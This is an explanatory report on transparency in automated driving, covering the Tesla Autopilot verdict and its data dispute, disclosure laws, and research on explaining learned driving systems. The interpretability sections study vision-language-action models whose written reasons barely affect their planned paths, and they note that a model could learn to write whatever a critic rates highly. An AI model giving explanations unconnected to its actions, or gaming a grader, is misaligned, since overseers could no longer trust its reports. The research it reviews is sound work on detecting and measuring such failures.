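In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's share is about $19.5 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the rest of the award as $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.6 million. In its motion, Tesla puts its compensatory share at $42.3 million, slightly less than these figures imply. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

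Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because of the missing snapshot. Its lawyers complained that the plaintiffs had repeatedly accused the company of a cover-up, although the judge had found none. The judge had ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts as telling the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. The expert was not on the jury, but if she was right, losing track of the file may have cost Tesla more in damages than the data in it did.

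Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the company in July, warning that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

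In September, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness and urged the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The size of the award, and whether Tesla has to pay it, therefore remain uncertain.

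The reporting order did not exist when Benavides Leon died. Today Tesla would have five days to report such a crash, on a form that includes a question about what data were available. But the order doesn't require a company to attach the snapshot or give it to the victim's family, so the family would probably still have to sue to get it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Some other authorities require information before they allow a car on the road, while the American order applies only after a crash. The table lists the main duties concerning automated driving.

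| Law | What companies disclose | To whom | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal: Standing General Order | crashes with the system engaged | NHTSA, which publishes most of it | yes, until April 2028 |
| California: DMV rules and a 2024 state law | collisions during testing; police notices of traffic violations by driverless cars | the DMV, which publishes the collision reports | yes; the notices since July 2026 |
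| UK: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | safety information from companies authorised to put self-driving cars on the road | the government and its inspectors | mostly not; the government plans the full system for late 2027 |
| EU: Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | design and safety documents before approval; serious incidents afterwards | the authority that approves the vehicle | yes, since 2022 |
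| UN: planned regulation on automated driving systems | a safety case, evidence of safety management, and reports from use on the road | the authority that approves the vehicle | no; the draft was due for a vote in June 2026 and could take effect in 2027 at the earliest |
| China: standard GB 44497-2024 | data from a recorder that manufacturers must install | investigators who read the recorder | yes, for new vehicle types since January 2026 |

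A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include more about the software than a crash report does, because the company has to explain why its design will cope with foreseeable dangers. But the approval authority doesn't normally publish it, so pedestrians have to rely on the authority's judgement and trust that its staff understood what they read.

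The British Act deals with the kind of conduct in the Cruise case. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and senior managers can be liable too. The threat to individuals may deter such conduct better than a fine that a large company can easily afford. Enforcement still depends on someone discovering the omission, and most of the Act has yet to take effect.

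The EU AI Act requires logs and information for users of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts AI that falls under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's direct duties. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new vehicle rules. The provisions on logging and information will therefore affect driving software only if the Commission adds similar ones to vehicle law.

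To protect national security, a US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 requires carmakers to disclose information about where their software comes from. Beginning with model year 2027, the rule bans the sale of connected passenger cars if their software for automated driving or external communications comes from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. Carmakers have to file declarations that they comply.

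Most of these duties concern crashes, other incidents or the company's procedures, so they don't always cover dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance without crashing, the order doesn't require its operator to report the delay. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them some other way.

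American policy also focuses more on testing how cars perform than on learning how their software works. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme whose name included "Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation", according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the partnership and the robotaxi company Zoox's exemption from parts of eight vehicle standards. The exemption lets NHTSA supervise Zoox more closely and expand the company's permitted operations as the technology matures, which gives the agency more leverage than a crash form would.

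A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would define driving skills and assess them with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Because Volkswagen used software that recognized emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, regulators would have good reason to add surprise tests and records from ordinary driving.

The states' role may also shrink. In a letter to Congress that July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, but also for a federal pilot programme that could override state laws. A national system could make reports easier to compare. But if it replaced California's rules with weaker ones, the public would lose disclosures and regulators would lose a source of pressure on companies, since it was California's DMV that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

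### The dispute over confidentiality

Carmakers have reasonable arguments for keeping some information private. In 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop the agency from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application that explained how its cars would handle emergencies and other difficult situations. Waymo argued that competitors could exploit these details, and a court in Sacramento sided with the company. The material explained much more about how the software makes decisions than a crash report does, so it would have been unusually useful to the public and probably to competitors too.

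Tesla made a similar argument when the Washington Post sued NHTSA for information missing from the public crash reports. It feared that competitors could use the software versions to work out how well each one performed. They probably could, but the same comparison would help buyers decide whether to trust the latest update and help outside researchers notice if an update made the car worse. A version number also doesn't show how Tesla wrote the code, so the trade-secret argument is much stronger for design documents than for version numbers and crash descriptions.

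Security is a better reason to withhold some technical details, such as a list of obstacles that a car fails to recognise, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. But Cruise's omission protected nobody from attackers, because reporting that the taxi had stopped and then dragged a woman would not have shown anyone how to cause another such failure.

Companies also object that published reports invite misleading comparisons, and here they have a good case. NHTSA warns that some earlier reports classified level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. The order also doesn't collect the distance that each fleet drives. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 10 million kilometres and another reports 10 in 1 million (the figures are invented). The first has four times as many crashes, but its rate is less than half as high:

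40 / 10 = 4 crashes per million kilometres

10 / 1 = 10 crashes per million kilometres

Even comparing these rates would be unfair if one fleet drove on quiet suburban roads and the other in a crowded city centre, or if one company learned of a larger share of its crashes than the other. Such comparisons mislead because the public has too little information, so publishing distances, types of road and the severity of each crash would do more to prevent them than hiding the reports would. Careful studies of crash rates also depend on such data.

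Secrecy can also hurt the companies themselves. Stanford CIS's *Driverless cars are growing in number* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who said that a lack of transparency could shape how people see the industry, because the public will be judging whether these companies are trustworthy. One company's incident can also make people distrust competitors that had nothing to do with it. An honest robotaxi company therefore has some reason to want strict rules for everyone, since customers can't easily tell which of its rivals is hiding something.

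A workable compromise would separate the public report from the full record. The company would publish a plain account of what happened, including the software version, and within a few days deposit an unedited copy of the recording with an independent body. Investigators, courts and injured people could then ask that body for access, without relying on the company's internet connection or its search of its own servers. The American order doesn't require such a deposit. A deposit would have helped most in the Benavides case, where Tesla received the snapshot after the crash and then told the family's lawyers that it couldn't find it.

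## Looking inside learned driving systems, 2016 to 2026

Tesla's snapshot was valuable to the Benavides family because it could show what the car had detected as well as what it did. A learned driving system may produce nothing as readable between receiving camera images and planning a path. Since 2016, researchers have tried to make these systems easier to understand, at first by highlighting the parts of an image that affected the steering and later by training networks to produce explanations in words. These explanations have been easier to produce than to check, because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with.

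### Maps of the pixels that influenced steering

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at the chipmaker Nvidia to steer from one forward-facing camera. It learned from road images paired with a human driver's steering, without being trained to detect the outline of a road. Nvidia later named the network PilotNet.

A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, published a way to see which parts of an image mattered to it. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Three more layers turn these features into a steering command. The method works backwards from the deepest feature maps:

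1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid in the layer before it.
3. Multiply the two grids, so that a spot stays bright only if it is bright in both.
4. Repeat until the grid is as large as the camera image, then lay it over the image.

The results looked sensible. The overlay highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without markings, it highlighted the parked cars along the side. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that was probably not in the training data.

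Bojarski and colleagues then tested the maps on 200 images. They shifted the highlighted regions sideways, together with a 30-pixel margin, and left the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is a good test because it changes the input and measures the output, instead of relying on whether the map looks plausible. But it shows only that the highlighted regions matter as a group, and the margin adds many pixels that the map didn't highlight. A similar map for the car that braked on a clear road might highlight a plastic bag and a lane marking. An investigator would learn where to look, but not which of the two caused the stop or whether the network had treated the bag as a person.

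### Attention with causal filtering

Engineers can also build the highlighting into the network. An attention layer gives each part of the image a weight, and the network multiplies that part's features by the weight before using them. Parts with a weight near zero can hardly affect the steering, while parts with a high weight may or may not affect it.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added a step to test whether the parts of an image that their network weighted heavily affected its steering predictions. The network divided the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, weighted the cells and predicted how sharply to turn. A program then scattered 500 points over the image, most densely where the weights were high, and grouped neighbouring points into blobs. It blacked out one blob at a time in the original image and ran the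 network again. If the prediction was no worse, the program deleted the blob from the map of weights.

On two sets of driving videos, 62% and 58% of the blobs in the unfiltered attention maps were spurious, meaning they had no measurable effect on the steering. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The attention layer has to pass such places on for closer processing, even though most of them contain no sign.

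The attention layer reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On one dataset, the average steering error in testing was 2.54 degrees without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with it, depending on a setting.

The filter can also discard real causes, because it blacks out blobs one at a time. If the left and right lane markings were each enough to keep the car straight, blacking out either one would change nothing, and the filter would discard both. A black patch is also unusual on a road, and the network may react to the patch itself.

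Attention without such a filter has worked less well on other driving networks. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) applied it to Waymo's driving network ChauffeurNet and got vague attention maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

### Scrambling the network

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer do its job, so a map that explained its decisions should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

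The maps from two of the methods changed as they should. One was the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces much crisper pictures, stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. People could still make out the shape of a bird in its maps after several rounds of scrambling, although the maps no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against.

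Adebayo and colleagues explain the crisp pictures by showing that they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. A map may therefore trace a pedestrian only because the pedestrian has a clear outline, and a viewer would take this as proof that the network had recognised a person.

They tested methods other than PilotNet's, but PilotNet's algorithm has a related weakness because it uses only the feature maps from the convolutional layers. Scrambling the three layers that turn features into steering would not change the picture, even though the car could no longer steer. The shift test is therefore much better evidence than the pictures, but engineers would have to repeat it for each new network.

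*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the scrambling test's results depend on the images used. It used images containing several objects and networks trained to name only one of them, so a good map should highlight only that object. Guided backpropagation passed the test under these conditions. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps are always useless.

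Researchers have nevertheless kept using the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects, as a car's perception software does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose maps changed when the weights were scrambled. Passing the test rules out one serious fault, but a map that depends on the weights can still mislead people about a particular decision.

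### Sentences learned from onlookers

Passengers can take in a sentence more easily than a heat map. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset for training models to write such sentences. It contains 6,984 videos of people driving, about 77 hours of footage. Paid annotators who knew the American rules of the road watched the videos and imagined that they were driving instructors. For each of more than 26,000 actions, they wrote what the driver did and why, for example that the car was changing lanes because a school bus ahead was stopping.

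Kim and colleagues trained one network to predict acceleration and changes of course, and a second to write the sentences. The second network received the first one's commands. To connect the sentences more closely to the driving, they gave both networks attention maps and added a penalty during training whenever the maps differed:

penalty = λ × Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the driving network's weight for region i of the image, βᵢ is the writing network's weight for the same region, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is zero if the maps are identical. In another version, both networks shared a single map. A third version had no such link, and Kim and colleagues called its output "rationalizations".

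Human judges rated the results for 250 stretches of video. At least two of three judges accepted the explanation in 165 cases (66.0%) for the version with the penalty, 156 (62.4%) for the shared map and 160 (64.0%) for the rationalizations. The five-case lead over the rationalizations is too small to show that the link helped, although scores based on similarity to the human sentences favoured the linked versions. All three versions did much better at describing what the car did, with over 90% of descriptions accepted.

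The judges could assess whether a reason fitted the video, but not whether it was connected to the driving network. In one example, the driving network's attention was on a slow vehicle ahead. The linked versions gave that vehicle as the reason, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right, and a passenger could have believed either.

The training data also limit what such a system can explain. The annotators were onlookers who guessed at human drivers' reasons, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect true explanations of what a network was doing. An onlooker would hardly ever write that a driver braked because he mistook a shadow for a cyclist. The data therefore contain almost no examples of the explanation that an investigator would most need after a needless stop.

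Later datasets added more detail, for instance by marking the objects that influenced each decision. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of this work, reports that people found explanations about objects more persuasive than highlighted pixels. It also warns that the explanations need not correlate with the decisions. BDD-X is still in use, and *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for models that explain driving.

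### Language and driving in one model

Since about 2023, companies have built vision-language-action models, which take in images and produce both text and a path for the car. They start with a large model that already handles images and language, and train it further on driving.

In 2023 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving. Its training data included remarks by expert drivers who talked while they drove. These remarks are closer to the driver's own reasons than an onlooker's guess would be. LINGO-2, from 2024, drove the car as well as commenting. Waymo's research model EMMA, also from 2024, is based on Google's Gemini and writes the planned path as text. Before writing the path, it can write out the important objects and a decision.

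Nvidia (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, gives a detailed account of how such a model learns to state reasons. Nvidia criticises earlier datasets for vague advice such as "be cautious", for irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and for reasons that refer to events still in the future. Its annotators therefore follow a fixed procedure:

1. They start from a moment just before the driver reacts to something, usually by half a second.
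2. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list what might matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.
3. They watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding, changing lanes and stopping at a red light.
4. They write a short text that connects the decision to causes from the earlier list.

People check about a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as GPT-5 carry out similar steps for the rest. Nvidia also used GPT-5 to grade the labels, and found that its grades agreed with those of human graders 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. The procedure produces better labels, but a person or an AI model still writes them after the fact about another driver, as in BDD-X.

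Nvidia first trains Alpamayo-R1 to imitate the written reasons and the human driver's path together. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training strengthens those that score highly. The score combines another AI model's rating of the reasoning, the agreement between the reasoning and the path, and the quality of the path. Nvidia reports that this stage improved the reasoning by 45% and its agreement with the path by 37%.

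While the car drives, the model processes the images and the car's recent motion, then writes out its reasoning. A separate part, the action expert, receives the model's internal results for the images, motion and text, and produces a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The text can therefore influence the path, but it doesn't have to, because the images may already contain everything the action expert needs.

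According to Nvidia, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation it left the road 35% less often. In road tests it took 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. These figures suggest that learning to reason in words can improve driving, but they don't show that the words explain a particular manoeuvre.

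Other designs connect the text and the path more weakly or not at all. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that derive the two separately from the same visual features, so the text may only explain the action afterwards. Long reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so engineers have a practical reason to compute the path without it.

### Answers that don't need the road

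One way to test a model's explanations is to remove the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark built for this purpose. It has 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and explanation, under 17 conditions. The images are clear in some conditions and degraded in others, and in one the model gets only the text.

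The models often gave plausible answers without the visual evidence to support them. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) cites one reason their accuracy could remain high. In a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, the correct answer is "going straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a program could reach that score without a camera by always choosing it. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can explain what happened on a particular road.

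Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, designed questions that are harder to answer by habit. They sort the things in a scene into three kinds:

- An active object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the last two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or direction would be different.
- A dormant object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.
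- A distractor is visible but irrelevant, like a van parked well out of the way.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such objects, including what would have happened if something had been different. Most questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, so blind guessing would get about 46% right. Of 13 models, 10 of them built for driving, the best answered 70.6% correctly and four scored below chance. Training for driving also made models worse at these questions, as the driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were based on.

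Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan a path for the altered scene. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths. However, the study compared at most 13 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and AI models helped produce the correct paths, with automatic checks and human audits. Many of the planned paths either hardly changed when the scene did or changed far too much. This is a more direct sign that the models had not applied the altered facts to their driving.

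### Rewriting the reasons

How well a model answers questions doesn't show whether it bases its path on the reasons it writes. To find out, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the path changes too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

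Researchers kept the images the same and altered the model's own text before the model produced a path. In some trials they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. In others they changed the decision stated in the text, for instance from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing it on the right. They did this by rewriting the decision, negating it or using one from another scene.

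They measured the effect as the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

In an invented example, if a reversed decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning would be 0.6 metres. The table gives the actual averages in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far blanking the cameras moved the path.

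| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
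| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text generally mattered more than its meaning. Changing ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This fits ORION's design, in which the planner works from an internal summary and doesn't receive the written words.

Alpamayo-1.5's path shifted in response to all three kinds of changed decision. According to Manalu and colleagues, the model differs from the Alpamayo-R1 they tested only in having been trained with reinforcement learning. (The model in Nvidia's own paper was too.) The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection between text and path. But deleting the text moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it did, so Alpamayo-1.5 apparently didn't need a written reason to plan much the same path.

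Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because even the largest effect of a changed decision was only about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras has lost nearly everything it needs. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. However, distance alone doesn't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text gave.

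Resisting false text can also make a driving system safer. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" while the cameras still show the pedestrian, a good system should stop anyway. A small effect in such a test could therefore mean that the stated reason played no real part in planning the path, or that the system sensibly gave priority to the images. The result for AutoVLA is easier to interpret, because meaningless filler changed its path more than a false decision did.

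In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues left the text alone and erased from the images the object it cited as the reason for the decision. They used software that also removes shadows and reflections, and checked the edited images by hand. They tested 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. In their new text, the models never treated the erased object as still present. But the new path didn't always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

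They also compared the unedited texts with the paths. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance, and Alpamayo-R1's matched in 59 of 121.

This test probably makes the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Their texts often describe a "nudge", which Nvidia defines as a brief sideways movement around an obstacle before the car returns to its lane or position. Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended, so if a car nudged right as announced and then followed a bend to the left, its path could be counted as contradicting the text. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that its texts mostly described real turns.

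AutoVLA shows why agreement between text and path isn't enough. It scored well because the two matched in most cases, yet changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could produce both the text and the turn. A passenger who heard "turning left" and felt the car turn left would have no reason to suspect that the text had little effect on the turn.

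An earlier experiment by Song and colleagues, which Manalu and colleagues describe, suggests the same thing. Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Planning could remain strong without written reasoning or even images, but it got worse without the background text. They suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of the planning. Because they compared different models, their experiment can't show whether the text affected the path within any one model.

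### Training a model to mean its reasons

If a company can measure faithfulness, it can also train for it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with three equally weighted scores, for the accuracy of the path, the format of the text and faithfulness. A separate critic program called Pinocchio provides the faithfulness score. The study compares this method with simpler ones, including one that rewards only accurate paths and one that rewards reasons from which the path can be predicted.

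The last of these shows how hard it is to choose a good score. A model could score well by writing "turn left" before every left turn, even if its driving instruction caused the turn. A high rating from a critic may be harder to get, but a model can also learn to write whatever the critic rates highly. The study measures the outcome with a procedure based on Gemini, so another AI model judges success. Editing the reasons or the images, as Manalu and colleagues did, would be a useful separate check because it measures the path directly.

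### Keeping readable steps inside the system

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the car drive only on information that people can read. Kim and Canny describe a 2015 design by Chen and colleagues in which a neural network estimated quantities such as the curve of the lane and the distance to the vehicle in front. A simple controller calculated the steering from these numbers alone, so anyone reading them could see all the information about the road that the controller used.

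Kim and Canny estimate that driving from such a short list of quantities loses 40% or more of the steering accuracy, and note that it also limits the vocabulary for explanations. They were presenting a rival method, and the loss in a 2015 design is weak evidence of what a modern one would lose. The limited vocabulary is a more lasting problem, because the car can't respond to or report a police officer's hand signal if no number on the list represents it.

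Many newer systems keep readable outputs, but the path does not depend entirely on them. Alpamayo-R1, for example, uses a fixed list of driving decisions, which makes its text precise enough to compare with the path. Its action expert can still use the images when it plans the path.

Companies with cars on public roads have described their designs only in general terms. Tesla announced a single end-to-end network for city streets in its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software. Waymo has described a large learned model that predicts the movements of other road users and plans paths, with a separate check on the planned path. Investigators could read such predictions after a crash, as they did in Uber's log. But outsiders can't tell whether the car acted on a logged prediction unless the company also publishes tests showing whether changing a prediction changes the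 path.

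## What transparency of a learned driving system can mean

Suppose a driverless taxi with a learned driving system sometimes brakes hard under a certain railway bridge when nothing is in its way. After the company updates the software, the taxi passes under the bridge smoothly but begins to hesitate beside parked buses, which it rarely did before. A rider, a regulator and the company's own engineers might all want to know why the taxi braked and what the update changed.

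If people had written the driving software as rules, an engineer could find the rule that triggered the stop and compare the old code with the new. Process transparency, the Rio group's term for a program's openness about itself, works best for such software. Leite observed that if the running code implements the requirements, people can address transparency at a high level of abstraction by reading the requirements.

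A learned driving system has a requirement that its code implements, but it concerns the training. In a simple version, engineers collect n moments of human driving and adjust the network's weights θ to make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the set of camera images at moment i, yᵢ is the path the human drove, f_θ(xᵢ) is the path the network produces, and L measures how far apart the two paths are. Anyone with access to the training code can check that it trains the network this way. But no line of code implements the rule "stop for people and not for shadows", though the network may follow it because the human drivers did. If the engineers attached a requirements model to the taxi's software, as Mylopoulos recommended, people could read what behavior the engineers wanted, but they would still need tests to find out whether the taxi behaves that way.

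### The catalogue applied to a network

Portugal and colleagues note that engineers using the transparency catalogue have to judge whether it suits the setting. Its five groups differ greatly in how well they suit the taxi.

| Group | For a learned driving system | In the taxi's case |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | still applies | the company can release the weights, the training code and the test results |
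| Usability | applies to the tools around the network | an investigator needs a program that replays the stop |
| Informativeness | changes meaning | the useful information concerns the training data and the tests |
| Understandability | mostly fails | the network has layers, but engineers gave none of them the job of recognising bridges |
| Auditability | applies in part | engineers can trace each version, but can't easily explain a stop |

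Informativeness changes because a reader can learn almost nothing from a file of weights, even if it is complete, accurate and up to date. A list of how many bridges the training videos included, at what times of day and in what weather, would be far more informative.

A learned driving system fails to be understandable because qualities such as divisibility and dependence require parts with separate functions, while the cause of the car's stop may be spread across all the network's layers.

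A learned driving system meets some of the qualities under auditability better than others. It can still be traceable, since the company can record who retrained the network, when, why and with what data. Its validity can still be assessed, because people can discuss whether the taxi's intended behaviour is what they need. Verification becomes statistical, because testers can estimate how often the taxi brakes for shadows but can't prove that it never will. The system is harder to control, because engineers who want to change one behaviour have to retrain the network and see what else changes. Explanation is the least certain quality, because the written reasons and the paths were only loosely connected in the experiments on driving models.

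A learned system can also be audited before it is understood, contrary to the order of Cappelli's steps. A regulator could count the taxi's needless stops without understanding the network, much as the road tests revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions before any outsider had read the code.

### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. Companies and governments may keep the algorithm secret, most people can't read code, and the mathematics of machine learning doesn't match the way people reason. Disclosure rules can reduce secrecy, and an expert can help people who don't read code. Neither remedy would be enough to explain why a self-driving taxi stopped, because its own engineers have full access and the right training but may still not know.

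The distinction matters in practice because a company can use the mathematical difficulty of understanding neural networks to excuse ordinary secrecy. That difficulty does not justify withholding the video of the stop. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, also points out that writers sometimes treat opacity as a property of the system and sometimes as dependent on what people are able to know.

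"Interpretable" is no clearer a word than "transparent". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used it for several different things:

- Simulatability means that a person could work through every calculation, from input to result, in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether anyone can prove that it will arrive at a single solution.
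- Post-hoc interpretability means that people can get useful information from the model after the fact, such as a sentence or a highlighted image, without learning how it works.

The taxi's network has none of the first three properties, except that people can look at its inputs. But Lipton warns that older methods, such as a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Nobody could have worked through Toyota's throttle program by hand either, although engineers could say what each part was for.

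Lipton also proposes a test for explanations given to people affected by a decision. An explanation should make claims that could turn out to be false, and people should be able to contest the decision if the claims are false. "The vehicle detected a pedestrian on the left" passes this test if someone can compare it with the video and the company has to act on a mistake, while "The vehicle responded to road conditions" is too vague to pass.

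### Transparency of a single run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, deals with the opacity that troubles even skilled people, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run, with particular data on a particular machine.

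Having one kind of transparency doesn't guarantee the others. With the weights and the camera images, engineers could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron in the taxi's network. They still wouldn't know why those responses together made the taxi brake, or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, they understand the learning algorithm but lack functional transparency of the algorithm the network learned.

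Run transparency is easier to achieve. Creel's example is telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the program would not reveal such an error. For run transparency of the taxi's stop, the company would have to save the images, the exact version of the weights and the state of the hardware, so that engineers could rerun the stop and change one thing at a time.

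A Tesla update from October 2021 shows how useful this kind of knowledge can be. Soon after Tesla sent version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to owners in a test programme, some of their cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version and recalled 11,704 cars. According to its recall report, two chips in the car's computer could lose contact with each other after waking from a low-power state. The neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently, and the software misjudged the speed of other vehicles. Even someone who understood the networks' weights perfectly would not have found this fault from them, because it lay in how the computer ran the networks.

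In other cases the mistake comes from the training data. Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network had learned to associate with the word "dumbbell". The pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Researchers usually correct such a mistake by retraining with better examples, since they can't easily tell which neurons to edit. The taxi may have a similar problem if many drivers in the training videos slowed under bridges because there was a junction just beyond. Engineers could add videos of people driving steadily under bridges, but retraining would adjust the rest of the network too, including whatever governs how the taxi drives beside buses.

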